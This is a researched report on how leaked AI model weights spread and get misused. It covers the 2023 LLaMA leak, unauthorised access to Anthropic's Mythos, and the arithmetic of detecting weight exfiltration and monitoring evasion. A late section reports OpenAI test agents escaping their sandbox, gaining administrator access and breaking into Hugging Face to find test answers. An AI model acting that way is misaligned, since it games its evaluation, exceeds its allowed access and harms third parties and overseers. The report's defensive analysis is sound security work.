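# How fast leaked AI model weights spread and become misused

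## What is lost when weights leak, and which intervals matter

A large AI model, such as one that runs a chatbot, is essentially a very long list of numbers. These numbers are close to random at the start of training. The developer's computers have the model predict the next piece of a text, compare the prediction with the real continuation, and adjust the numbers slightly to improve later predictions. After a vast number of predictions, training stops, and the final numbers are the model's *weights*. To answer a question, a program converts the words into numbers, uses the weights to multiply and add them, and converts the result back into words, a process called *inference*. Anyone with a copy of the weights, suitable software and enough computing hardware has a working copy of the model.

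Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these models are called *open-weight models*. The companies with the most capable models mostly keep the weights on servers they control and let customers send requests over the internet. If those weights leak, the time available to act depends on how long someone could still find and delete every outside copy, and how long whoever has a copy needs to get the model running and use it to do harm. The first interval depends on how files spread, and the second on that person's hardware, skill and intentions.

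### Why a file is enough

The size of a model's file is the number of weights times the bytes each one takes up. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap portable drive. A trillion weights at the same precision take up two terabytes, which still fits on a single disk. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Most of that money pays for finding the right values for the weights. The file contains those values, so anyone who copies it gets them without having to repeat the search.

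*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of advanced models, equates obtaining the weights with having trained the model. This slightly overstates what a thief gains, because the thief does not get the training data or the staff who could build the next version, and still has to find machines to run the model. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) quotes Nevo and colleagues at the research institute RAND, who say more carefully that in some cases, but not all, the weights would let a malicious actor use the full model at a tiny fraction of its training cost. The difference matters little for timing, because the holder skips the months of training and any remaining delay comes from hardware, software and know-how.

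Only some of a developer's safeguards against misuse remain when a model's weights leak. Training can teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and a leaked copy keeps that training because it is stored in the weights. The other safeguards run on the developer's own machines, so they don't work on a copy that somebody else runs. They include filters that screen requests and answers, account checks, and staff or software watching for suspicious use. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defended the safeguards of its model Fable 5 in June 2026 in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It conceded that some users would get past the refusals, and said it relied on monitoring to catch them and shut them down and kept customer data for 30 days to study such attempts.

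Even the refusals are a weak protection once the weights leak, because *fine-tuning* (further training of a finished model on a small dataset) can undo them. Bengio and colleagues concluded that stolen weights of a closed model would pose much the same risks as an open-weight release, possibly without any of the mitigations. A developer that finds a flaw in a hosted model can fix it for every customer, but it cannot fix leaked copies.

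### Four events that go by the same name

News reports use "leak", "hack" and "breach" for at least four different events.

| Event | What the outsider has | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Public leak | The weights, along with anyone else who finds the link | Ask hosts to take copies down; private copies are out of reach |
| Covert theft | The weights, in one intruder's or insider's hands | Nothing, until it notices the loss |
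| Unauthorised access to a hosted model | A way to send requests | Cancel the credentials or switch the model off |
| Source code leak | Programs that people wrote | Change the code; the weights are still in-house |

The 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA model belongs in the first row. The leaked source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, belongs in the last row because it was only the program around the model, and anyone who had it still had to pay Anthropic for the model's answers. One kind of event can also lead to another. A thief may publish what they stole, and a stolen password may be the first step towards stealing the weights.

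The case that best shows why the third row is different began on 7 April 2026. That day, according to Tech Brew's *Random Discord group got Anthropic Mythos before CISA* (2026), Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release, and offered it to more than 40 firms and institutions. A handful of people in a private online forum gained access the same day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) made this public two weeks later.

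One member of the forum worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), the group combined that person's credentials with details from a data breach at Mercor, a recruiting and training startup, to work out where the model was. The group supported its account with screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment and had no indication that its own systems were affected.

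*A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) uses "leaked" in its headline, but the group did not copy the weights in any of these accounts. It had a way to send requests to the model. According to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, its members gave the model only simple jobs, such as building websites, so that Anthropic would not notice them and shut them out. Someone with the weights on their own machine would have no such reason to limit how they used the model.

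It is not publicly known whether Anthropic shut the group out. The group still had access when the story broke, and VKTR noted soon afterwards that the company had not confirmed any revocation. Events in June showed that Anthropic had the means to revoke access. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, it received a US government order barring all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and its underlying model, Mythos 5, and it responded by disabling both for every customer. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports, from a source familiar with the company, that Anthropic had 90 minutes to pull its newest model. Anthropic could also cut access selectively. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some early testers, including Cisco, kept the older preview version while the EU's cybersecurity agency lost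 it. A developer can revoke access to a model it hosts, but no order of this kind would have let Anthropic disable a copied weights file.

Criminals resell such access by taking over a company's account with an AI provider, a practice known as "LLMjacking". Greig (2026) reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that Google's incident responders saw fraudulent charges above $100,000 in a single day and totals of up to $1 million before the victims revoked access. The damage comes within hours, faster than most people could set up a large stolen model, but here too it ends once the credentials are revoked.

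### The moments to date

When the file itself has gone, somebody at the developer or in government has to put dates, or at least estimates, to eight moments.

| Moment | What it settles |
|---|---|
| 1. The weights leave the developer's systems (*exfiltration*) | The start of every count |
| 2. The developer discovers the loss | The *discovery lag* ends |
| 3. A second, independent copy exists | The first holder can no longer take the file back alone |
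| 4. The last chance of recall passes | The *recall window* closes: nobody can now find and delete every copy |
| 5. The model first runs well enough for the holder's purpose | The *time to use* ends |
| 6. The safeguards are gone | The model no longer refuses |
| 7. Somebody first does harm with it | The *time to misuse* ends |
| 8. Misuse becomes widespread | The harm no longer depends on one holder |

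The durations matter mostly in relation to each other. The discovery lag *D*, the recall window *R* and the time to misuse *M* all run from the moment the weights leave. When the developer learns of the loss, it has *R* − *D* left to recover the copies and *M* − *D* left to prepare for harm, less the time its response takes. Either figure can be negative. Suppose the Mythos group had copied the weights on 7 April and passed them beyond recall two days later, and Anthropic had learned of it only from the press on 21 April. Then *R* would be 2 days and *D* 14, so recall would have become impossible 12 days before Anthropic learned of the loss. With hosted access, the same delay would give the group two weeks of unauthorised use and whatever answers it saved.

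The events in the table can happen in a different order. In a public leak, the second copy and the discovery can happen within the same hour, because the post that spreads the file also reveals the loss. The first successful run comes later, and a separate time-to-use interval begins with each new downloader.

If the theft is secret, the developer discovers it only after the first harmful use, or never. A foreign intelligence service, for example, could run the model, strip its refusals and put it to work while the developer still believes the weights are safe. A second independent copy may never exist, since a thief who wants an advantage has reason not to share it. Even with a single copy, the recall window may have been closed from the start, because nobody can delete a file they do not know is missing, or one that sits on another government's computers. The number of copies is therefore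 a poor guide to whether recall is possible, and who holds them matters at least as much.

Harmful use and the discovery of the theft can also come at different points in the sequence. Harmful use can begin before the safeguards are removed, because people can sometimes get harmful answers out of an intact model by splitting a request into innocent-looking steps. The harm may also reveal the theft, if investigators trace an attack back to a model the attacker should not have had. In that case, moments 2 and 7 nearly coincide, and *M* − *D* is about zero.

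### Confirmed thefts

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. But a company may not notice a theft or may keep quiet about it, and a thief who wants to use the model has no reason to announce it. Their review also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers. The finding is therefore weak evidence that no state has ever taken a model, but better evidence that nobody has stolen and published a leading model, which would be hard to miss.

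A 2026 case at Fireworks AI, which runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers, comes close to changing the count. On 6 October the company discovered that somebody was using its internal credentials. It said in its first notice that it had found no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets (林, 2026, *警惕AI資安風險*). On 24 October intruders got in again, through an outside cloud provider, and reached the company's development machines. On 9 November Fireworks corrected its first notice, saying the early October breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of accounts (quoted in Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026). Fireworks took about a month after discovering the breach to report that it had affected models.

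The Fireworks incident is probably the first publicly confirmed intrusion to reach model weights, but it is too early to call it the theft of a working model. Fireworks confirmed access, but not that anyone took a usable copy. The Chinese-language accounts by 林 and by 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, both specify model weights, but they translate "incomplete" differently. One word suggests that parts were missing, which might stop the model from running, and the other that training had not finished, in which case the model may well run. The models belonged to unnamed customers, and some may have been adaptations of open-weight models that anyone can download.

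A second possible case of model theft is easier to rule out. Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-weight models, disclosed in July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. According to the notice, as reproduced in OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached internal datasets and several service credentials, neither of which is a model. By early December 2026 nobody had publicly confirmed the theft of a finished model from a leading developer.

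The LLaMA leak does not count against this, because no intruder took the weights from Meta's systems. Meta had given them to researchers who applied, and somebody passed them on to the open internet. Bengio and colleagues likewise list theft and leakage as separate ways for closed weights to get out. The distinction soon stops mattering for how the file spreads, since a copy works the same whoever released it. The LLaMA leak also happened in public, so there are dated posts about it, which no covert theft has yet provided.

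## The LLaMA leak of 2023, from first post to hobbyist versions

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models with about 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. The models leaked a week later. Three days after the leak, someone had the largest one running on a single rented graphics card. Within four weeks, anyone could download a ready-made program and chat with a LLaMA-based model on an ordinary computer.

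### Access by application

Meta announced the models on 24 February 2023 in *Introducing LLaMA*, presenting them as a way for researchers without large computing facilities to study how such systems work and fail. It published the code but released the weights only under a noncommercial licence, to people in universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories whose applications it approved one at a time. Each approved applicant received a personal download link.

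Although Meta restricted access to the weights, Guillaume Lample, one of the researchers behind LLaMA, described them as "open and available" on the day of the announcement, in a post copied in Marginal Revolution's *New Facebook/Meta LLMs* (2023). Meta may also have vetted applicants lightly. The Decoder, an AI news site, pointed to numerous Reddit comments saying that Meta gave people access without much questioning. Anonymous comments are weak evidence, but the arrangement still relied on applicants' good faith, because nothing technical stopped anyone with the files from passing them on.

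### The first post and the first mirror

A user named llamanon posted the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, in a thread where people test how well chatbots role-play. The post contained a torrent, a small file that lets downloaders fetch pieces of a much larger one from each other's computers, so nobody can stop the copying by switching off one server.

Accounts differ on the date of the leak. Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* gives the most exact time, about 9:45 pm Indian time (16:15 UTC) on Thursday, 2 March. The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online* and CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* both give Friday, 3 March. Time zones do not explain the difference, since Thursday evening in India was Thursday morning in the United States. The two American outlets probably used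 the day the link spread beyond 4chan. Wikipedia's *LLaMA* article, as it stood in May 2023, gives 2 March and cites the 4chan thread itself, so Thursday is the better date. Counting from 16:15 UTC that day could overstate the intervals below by a day or so.

A user soon proposed on Meta's GitHub page for LLaMA that Meta save bandwidth by adding the torrent link to its instructions. On 4 March another user proposed adding links to copies on Hugging Face. According to the Wikipedia article, Meta had not replied to the torrent proposal as of 25 March.

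The fullest record of the copying comes from Shawn Presser, an independent AI researcher who posts as shawwn. He published the transcript of an interview he gave The Verge on 6 March. Presser started downloading the torrent, saw that it would take more than 16 hours, and looked through the files that had already arrived. They included a short download script containing the leaker's personal download link from Meta, which the leaker had apparently included by accident. The link still worked and was far faster than the torrent. Presser put the script on GitHub and announced it publicly.

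The four models together came to 235,164,838,073 bytes, or about 235 GB. The notes that Presser kept with the script, *llama-dl*, and the interview give these figures for downloading all of it:

| Route | Speed | Time for all four models |
|---|---|---|
| Torrent, estimate in the interview | About 4 MB/s (implied) | Over 16 hours |
| Torrent, as of 4 March | About 11 MB/s | About 6 hours |
| Meta's own link | About 200 MB/s, with peaks of 220 | 19 minutes 21 seconds |
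| Presser's mirror | About 40 MB/s | 98 minutes |

The two torrent figures can both be right, because a torrent's speed depends on how many people are sharing complete copies. The figure for Meta's link is a best case. Presser also gave an average speed of 120 MB/s for that link, at which the download would take 33 minutes. This fits his recollection that he was experimenting with the model within about half an hour. Even the average is close to a gigabit per second, which in 2023 was more typical of a server in a data centre than of a home connection.

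Meta closed the link within two hours of Presser's announcement, and he logged the closure at 2:43 am US Central time on 5 March. Presser said he then copied the files to a storage service that charged nothing for outgoing data. Hosting companies usually charge for every gigabyte that leaves their servers, so a popular model could have cost him thousands of dollars. He logged a working mirror at 3:58 am, 75 minutes after the closure, though in the interview he said 90 minutes.

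Meta reacted to Presser's announcement quickly, in two hours, but its link was still delivering the weights about 64 hours after llamanon's post to anyone who noticed it in the torrent. Closing the link by then made little difference to whether Meta could get the model back. A person who began the torrent on Thursday and needed the full 16 hours would have had everything by Friday morning, two days before Meta closed the link. Presser's mirror mostly made downloading more convenient. His announcement drew more than 140,000 views by 6 March, and he guessed that thousands of people had downloaded the model.

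### Meta's takedowns and the senators' letter

Meta publicly treated the leak as an attempt by some people to get around its approval process. A spokesperson told CyberScoop that the company still believed its release strategy balanced responsibility and openness. *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate* (Guzman, 2023) reported that Meta would not give up its open research practices.

Meta also began sending takedown notices, which are legal requests that a host remove material. According to the Wikipedia article, Meta asked Hugging Face to remove its copies on 6 March, and Hugging Face complied. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* quoted part of the notice but said the repository was on GitHub. This is probably a mistake, since Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, posted the notice and warned his users against uploading the weights. The weights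 later reappeared on Hugging Face in Neko-Institute-of-Science's *LLaMA-7B-HF*, a converted copy of the smallest model, and its page offered a torrent, labelled 4 April, of all four sizes.

A contractor working for Meta (2023) sent GitHub a notice dated 20 March, 18 days after the first post and 15 days after Presser's mirror went up. It listed only the page where Presser had posted the script. Other users had copied that page, and Meta alleged that most of the copies also infringed, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories. These repositories held copies of a short script that fetched the weights from elsewhere, and the notice did not cover the torrent or the storage behind the mirror.

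A draft counter-notice dated 31 March argued that nobody can hold copyright in a neural network trained on public data. The published text opens with an instruction to write such a document and has blanks for the sender's name and address, so it does not show that anyone sent it. Presser's page is readable on GitHub again, with an added note that Meta had shut off the original link.

Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up in the worst position of all, with a model still fairly closed to the general public but open to every malicious actor who looked for it. If anything, the takedowns made this worse for a while, because they removed the convenient copies that people who worry about licences would have used, but left the torrent available to everyone else.

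On 6 June, 96 days after the first post, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Hawley's office published the letter under the title *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023). The senators called the full model's appearance online regrettable but predictable, and wrote that Meta appeared to have made no meaningful assessment of the risk before releasing it. They asked Meta to say by 15 June how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them, and what it had done since to track where the model went. They also asked whether Meta had considered giving researchers access through its own servers, which would have let it cut off a user, as Anthropic could with its hosted models in 2026. They acknowledged that open models help outsiders find flaws and keep a few companies from dominating the field. The letter came far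 too late to limit LLaMA's spread, and its questions were mainly relevant to how Meta would handle the next model.

### Running the model, and running it well

People had the models running over the first weekend. Analytics India Magazine reported that the smallest one needed close to 30 GB of graphics memory at first, more than ordinary gaming cards had. Users then fitted it onto one RTX 3060, a mid-range gaming card, using a software library for *quantisation*. This method stores each weight with fewer bits, which saves memory but loses some quality. One developer ran the model on a desktop computer's ordinary processor and got several words a second.

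The largest model took hardly longer to get running. A Hacker News forum user ran it at eight bits per weight on one A100, a data-centre graphics card, which he rented for $1.50 an hour. Presser copied the comment into *llama-dl* at 9:51 am Central time on 5 March, just under 72 hours after the first post. Most people did not own the hardware that the largest version required, as Stella Biderman, who directs the AI research group EleutherAI, told The Verge, but they could rent it cheaply. She said hardware would be the "number one constraint" on using LLaMA.

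The models' output that weekend was often bad. Presser remembered the consensus on Twitter being that LLaMA was a disappointment. One person asked it about the meaning of life and got a rambling reply in which the speaker said she was not really a party girl.

Presser blamed the sample code that Meta had published with the model. A language model gives each possible next piece of text a probability, and a separate program picks one. The *temperature* setting controls how readily the program picks less probable pieces, and a *repetition penalty* lowers the odds of recently used ones. Meta's code had a temperature of 0.8, which Presser thought much too high, and no repetition penalty, so the model tended to keep writing about the same thing. His opinion of the model improved as he adjusted the settings one by one. On the night he posted the script, he had doubted that LLaMA matched OpenAI's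 standard, partly because the second-largest version seemed unable to identify Captain Picard of *Star Trek*. On 6 March he told The Verge that it felt very close to the best version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. The next afternoon he added a link to the improved settings for others to use.

He based his verdict on a few hours of *Star Trek* prompts, and he was an enthusiast. But the Hacker News user had reached a similar diagnosis a day earlier. Both blamed the missing repetition penalty, but they disagreed about temperature, which the Hacker News user had needed to set fairly high, so the missing penalty is the safer explanation. Meta also reported that even the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most benchmarks, which suggests that the weights had been good all along.

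Another reason newcomers found the model weak was that nobody had trained it to hold a conversation. People were used to asking ChatGPT questions, but LLaMA only continued text, so Presser advised them to write "Simply put, the theory of relativity is" and let it finish the sentence.

An estimate of the time to use depends on whether it counts to the first run or the first good run. Here, the two were at most a few days apart, and the obstacle was a handful of settings. A developer that concluded from that weekend's complaints that the model it had lost was weak would have had to revise that view by Tuesday.

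### Onto laptops, and into chatbots

On 10 March, eight days after the first post, Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Sofia, released llama.cpp, a program for running LLaMA on a MacBook without a separate graphics card. It stored each weight in four bits, which shrank the smallest model from 13.5 GB to about 4 GB and the next smallest from 26 GB to just under 8 GB. In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, Willison (2023) described running the smallest model on his laptop that same night and the 13-billion-parameter version the next morning. He had expected to wait a few more years before he could run a GPT-3-class model on his own machine.

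Within days, other people had the program running on smaller devices, though at first only as a stunt. On 12 March Artem Andreenko reported running the smallest model on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist computer the size of a bank card, at ten seconds per token (a token is a word or part of one). The next day somebody had it running on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token. Willison noted in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* that by 14 March an older Pixel 5 managed one token per second. Another developer had meanwhile reduced installation to two short commands.

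Then came versions that could follow instructions, which people made by fine-tuning.

| Project | Date in 2023 | Days since first post | What it added | Reported training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp | 10 March | 8 | Ran on an ordinary laptop | None, as it needed no training |
| Alpaca | 13 March | 11 | Followed instructions | Under $600 |
| Alpaca-LoRA | 14 March | 12 | Similar training on a home computer | Five hours on one gaming card |
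| Vicuna | Second half of March | Uncertain | A better 13-billion-weight chatbot | $300 |
| GPT4All | By 29 March | 27 at most | Ready-made programs for Mac, Windows and Linux | $100 |

In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues at Stanford (2023) fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples of instructions with suitable answers. In a preliminary evaluation, they found that it behaved much like one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models. This is not clear evidence of what the leak made possible, because Meta approved applications for access from researchers like them. The leak mattered more for people who wanted to repeat the work at home.

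Eric Wang's *Alpaca-LoRA* (2023) let hobbyists fine-tune LLaMA. Its first commit was made on the afternoon of 13 March, and one labelled "Ready to go" followed about 25 hours later. The project used *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to them. Suppose a table of weights has *d* rows and *k* columns. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all *d* × *k* numbers. LoRA instead trains one table of *d* × *r* numbers and another of *r* × *k*, where *r* is small, and adds their product to the original table. If *d* and *k* are both 4,096 and *r* is 8, LoRA trains about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The correction is also a small separate file, so people could share it without sharing Meta's weights.

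The figures for Vicuna and GPT4All come from SemiAnalysis' *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, a leaked memo in which a Google researcher argued that hobbyists were overtaking both companies. People often use its timeline as a history of the leak, but some of its dates are wrong. It lists Gerganov running LLaMA on a MacBook on 18 March, a week after Willison wrote about doing so with Gerganov's program. It also places this after the Raspberry Pi run, which used the same program. The memo dates Vicuna to "the next day", 19 March, which is therefore doubtful too. Its date for GPT4All, 25 March, is at least consistent with Willison (2023), who on 29 March called it the easiest way to get a LLaMA-based chatbot running on one's own computer.

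Developers could make a chatbot for a few hundred dollars because Meta and OpenAI had already paid for the expensive parts. The few hundred dollars covered only the last step, fine-tuning, and left out the much larger sum Meta had spent training LLaMA. The examples used for fine-tuning also came largely from OpenAI's models. GPT-3 generated Alpaca's 52,000 examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo generated GPT4All's 800,000, and Vicuna's developers used ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online.

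Even so, the pace surprised people who knew the field. In his interview on 6 March, Presser expected someone to give LLaMA the kind of training that had turned GPT-3 into ChatGPT. He thought this would take two years at most and hoped it would take one. Alpaca, which used a simpler method, appeared a week later. According to the memo, the volunteer project Open Assistant had released a model with ChatGPT's kind of training by 15 April, and people who compared it with ChatGPT preferred it 48.3% of the time. Preferences in short chats are weak evidence of performance on harder tasks, but the training still came much sooner than Presser had forecast.

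The Stanford group withdrew its public demonstration of Alpaca on 21 March, eight days after launch. The group cited hosting costs and the inadequacies of its content filters, according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023). The code stayed online, so anyone with LLaMA's weights could still make and run their own Alpaca without a filter.

### Why it went so fast, and what has changed

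Meta designed LLaMA for people with little hardware, training fairly small models on an unusually large amount of text so that they would need little computing power for what they could do. A version fitted on a laptop by day eight as much because of that design as because of anybody's ingenuity after the leak. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up about 15 times as much space as the largest LLaMA. It would still download in about 14 hours at the speed of Presser's mirror, compared with 54 minutes for LLaMA. But no laptop of 2023 could have run it, even slowly, so the dates in the table above don't show how long someone who obtained such a model would need to get it running.

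Published code also saved time. Anyone who downloaded the weights could get Meta's program for running them and a paper describing the design, and Gerganov had both when he wrote llama.cpp. A thief who took only the weights of a closed model might have to work out the design first. But volunteers have since extended llama.cpp to many model families. If a leaked model resembled one of those, adapting the software might take less time than writing it did in March 2023.

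The hobbyists' role is harder to generalize to other cases. Thousands of people were trying the same files at once, and when one of them found a better setting, the rest had it within hours. An intelligence service that stole a model in secret would not have these volunteers, though it could assign paid engineers to the problem full-time. Some of the volunteers, including Presser and Gerganov, worked under their own names. Presser thought Meta would damage its standing among researchers if it pursued people for using something it had advertised as open. People who hosted a stolen frontier model would have more reason to fear prosecution, so there might be fewer public mirrors, but this is a guess because nobody has yet had to decide whether to host one.

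The LLaMA leak provides no figure for two of the most important intervals, the time needed to remove trained refusals and the time needed to detect a leak. The leaked models had no trained refusals to remove, and llamanon leaked them in public, so Meta had no hidden loss to detect.

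## Finding out that weights have gone, and whether a claimed leak is real

Meta learned of the LLaMA leak from the same public posts as everybody else. After a covert theft, weeks may pass before the developer notices, while the thief works on getting the model running. Suppose that work takes ten days from when the file arrives. If the developer notices on day eight, it has two days to prepare, and a plan that allows a week from the alarm would finish five days too late.

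An alarm is much more useful if it comes before the transfer finishes, because the developer can then cut the connection while the thief has only part of the file. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) assume in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that part of a model is far less valuable than the whole. If that is right, the developer has until the transfer finishes to prevent the loss.

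### How long a transfer takes

The transfer time is the file size divided by the upload rate the thief can use. That rate is usually well below the data centre's full connection speed, because a sudden surge in outgoing data may attract attention.

If the developer has the same probability *p* of noticing the thief on each day, Brown and colleagues put the thief's chance of going unnoticed for all *T* days of the transfer at (1 − *p*)^*T*. The table applies this formula to a one-terabyte file, with *p* at 5%.

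| Usable outgoing rate | Time for 1 TB | Chance of finishing unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| 200 MB/s, the speed of Meta's download link in 2023 | 83 minutes | Over 99% |
| 1,000 GB a day | 1 day | 95% |
| 100 GB a day | 10 days | 60% |
| 33 GB a day | 30 days | 21% |
| 5 GB a day | 200 days | 0.004% |

Compression can shorten all of these transfers, so a developer should not count on the thief having to move the full-sized file.

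A developer can slow the theft of weights by capping how much data its servers may send out, a defence that Brown and colleagues credit to Greenblatt (2024). The cap can be fairly tight for a model that only writes text. Brown and colleagues take ten pages of 500 words a day as typical use, which is about 30 kilobytes. Ten million such users would receive about 300 GB a day, so a terabyte of weights would take more than three days to send even if the thief used the whole allowance. The cap has to be higher if customers also want images, speech and video. It also doesn't stop an employee from carrying a drive out of the building, which Brown and colleagues leave out of their model.

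The weakest part of the formula is the fixed daily probability, which Brown and colleagues adopt for simplicity. Monitoring that misses an intruder on Monday because it doesn't cover a particular machine will miss the same intruder on Tuesday. Suppose there is an even chance that the thief is somewhere monitoring doesn't cover, where *p* is zero, and that *p* is otherwise 10%. The average chance of detection on the first day is still 5%, but the chance of going unnoticed for 30 days rises from 21% to 52%. After 200 days it is still about 50%. Slowing a thief down is therefore much less useful if monitoring doesn't cover the places where the thief is active.

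### Fast, intermediate and slow transfers

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, classify thefts by how much time they leave for a response. A fast transfer ends before anyone can intervene, so only automatic limits can stop it. An intermediate one takes days or weeks, which gives an incident-response team a chance to notice and act. A slow one takes months or years, by which time the model may no longer be worth having.

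How slow is slow enough depends on what the thief wants. A competitor loses interest once better models are on sale. Someone who wants to attack computer networks may still find a year-old model useful because its abilities have not declined, although defenders may have improved.

Rinberg and colleagues propose a way to slow thieves down. They consider an intruder who controls a server that runs the model and sends data out in the answers to customers. A language model picks its words partly at random, but the random numbers come from a known starting value, or *seed*. A separate, trusted machine with the same weights and seed should therefore pick almost the same words. Rounding differences between machines cause some mismatches even without tampering, and they estimate how likely these are. An answer that differs by more than rounding would likely explain is worth investigating.

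In a test on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model with 30 billion weights, the check limited an undetected thief to less than 0.5% of the outgoing capacity. For a 1 TB model on a system that sends out "1000Gb" a day, the paper estimates that the theft would take over 200 days instead of about one. This estimate works only if "Gb" means gigabytes, since 0.5% of 1,000 GB is 5 GB a day, which gives 200 days. The abbreviation normally means gigabits, and 1,000 gigabits is only 125 GB, so stealing a terabyte would take eight days even without the check. The check slows the theft two-hundredfold in either unit.

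The one-day starting point assumes that the thief takes over all the outgoing traffic, which would leave customers without answers, so the starting time for a real theft by this route would be longer. The false alarm rate is less certain. Rinberg and colleagues give it as below 10⁻² in their abstract and as 10⁻² per cent in their list of contributions. For every million honest items checked, the first would allow up to 10,000 false alarms and the second about 100. A security team could probably review a hundred, but might start ignoring ten thousand. The check also covers only the servers that answer customers, so a thief could take the weights from a backup or a training cluster instead.

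### How long intruders stay unnoticed

No public record shows how long model thieves go undetected, so the best available figures come from ordinary intrusions into company networks. Security firms call the time between an intruder's arrival and detection *dwell time*. *M-Trends 2026*, from Google's incident-response business Mandiant, draws on more than 500,000 hours of the firm's investigations in 2025 and gives a worldwide median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before. The median was 146 days in 2015, according to what appears to be a copy of a news report on the same figures, posted by Fixed Intel.

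A median of 14 days corresponds to a constant daily detection probability of about 4.8%, so the 5% in the table above is a reasonable figure for an average intrusion. But that average covers intruders with very different aims. Mandiant found that criminal groups sought immediate impact, while espionage groups and insiders tried to stay hidden as long as possible. It attributes the rise in the median to some intruders who stayed undetected for longer, often in network-edge equipment that keeps few records.

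A state that wants a model would probably behave like the second group. Endigest, a site of AI-written summaries and therefore a weak source, gives a dwell time of 122 days for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who get hired remotely under false identities. If that figure is right and is a median, the chance of detection on any given day is about 0.6%. A thief would then have an 84% chance of completing a 30-day transfer unnoticed and a 32% chance of completing a 200-day one.

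Actual dwell times may be longer, because the figures include only intruders who were eventually found. But an intruder who has been in a network for 122 days may not have been copying weights the whole time. Finding and reaching the weights takes time, and the developer may catch the intruder before the transfer starts.

Fixed Intel reports that victims detected the breach internally in 52% of cases and heard about it from an outside party in 34%. A developer therefore needs someone who can receive and judge outside warnings at any hour.

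### The intrusion at Hugging Face

An alarm can also go off without anyone understanding what it means. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face shows how much time can pass between an alarm, public disclosure and identification of the source. Neither company involved has reported a theft of model weights, but both published dates for the incident.

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on Thursday 16 July, in a notice on its site. It had detected the intruder earlier that week and knew an AI agent system was responsible, but not which model it used or who was running it. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own. It had been testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, and the agents had broken out of the test environment to look for the test answers.

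OpenAI's later technical report dates the compromise of Hugging Face's systems to 11–13 July, which means Hugging Face detected the intrusion and made it public within about five days. Identifying the source took longer. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity by agents on its internal systems, but at first nobody connected this with Hugging Face. OpenAI found the link on 20 July, nine days after the compromise began, when it discovered Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. The companies made the connection within a day of comparing the evidence each held.

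*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI team saw agents reach the internet without permission in May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about the same kind of test, and the on-call staff decided that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator access to an internal service. OpenAI took the service offline, closed the gaps it had found, and resumed the tests on 7 July. The agents were on the open internet again the next day. The June alert came two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, so the discovery lag would be negative if measured to the first alarm. For a developer deciding what to do, the lag ends only when someone with the authority to act understands what has happened.

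Investigations can now go quickly. Hugging Face used AI agents to work through more than 17,000 recorded events, and said this took hours instead of the usual days. It lost some time at the start because the hosted models it tried first refused to process material from a real attack, so it had to switch to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. Containment took longer. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the models responsible, but on 29 July it found and shut down one more version from the same family. After linking the attack to its models, OpenAI took nine days to find every version running on computers it controlled.

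### Testing whether a posted file is real

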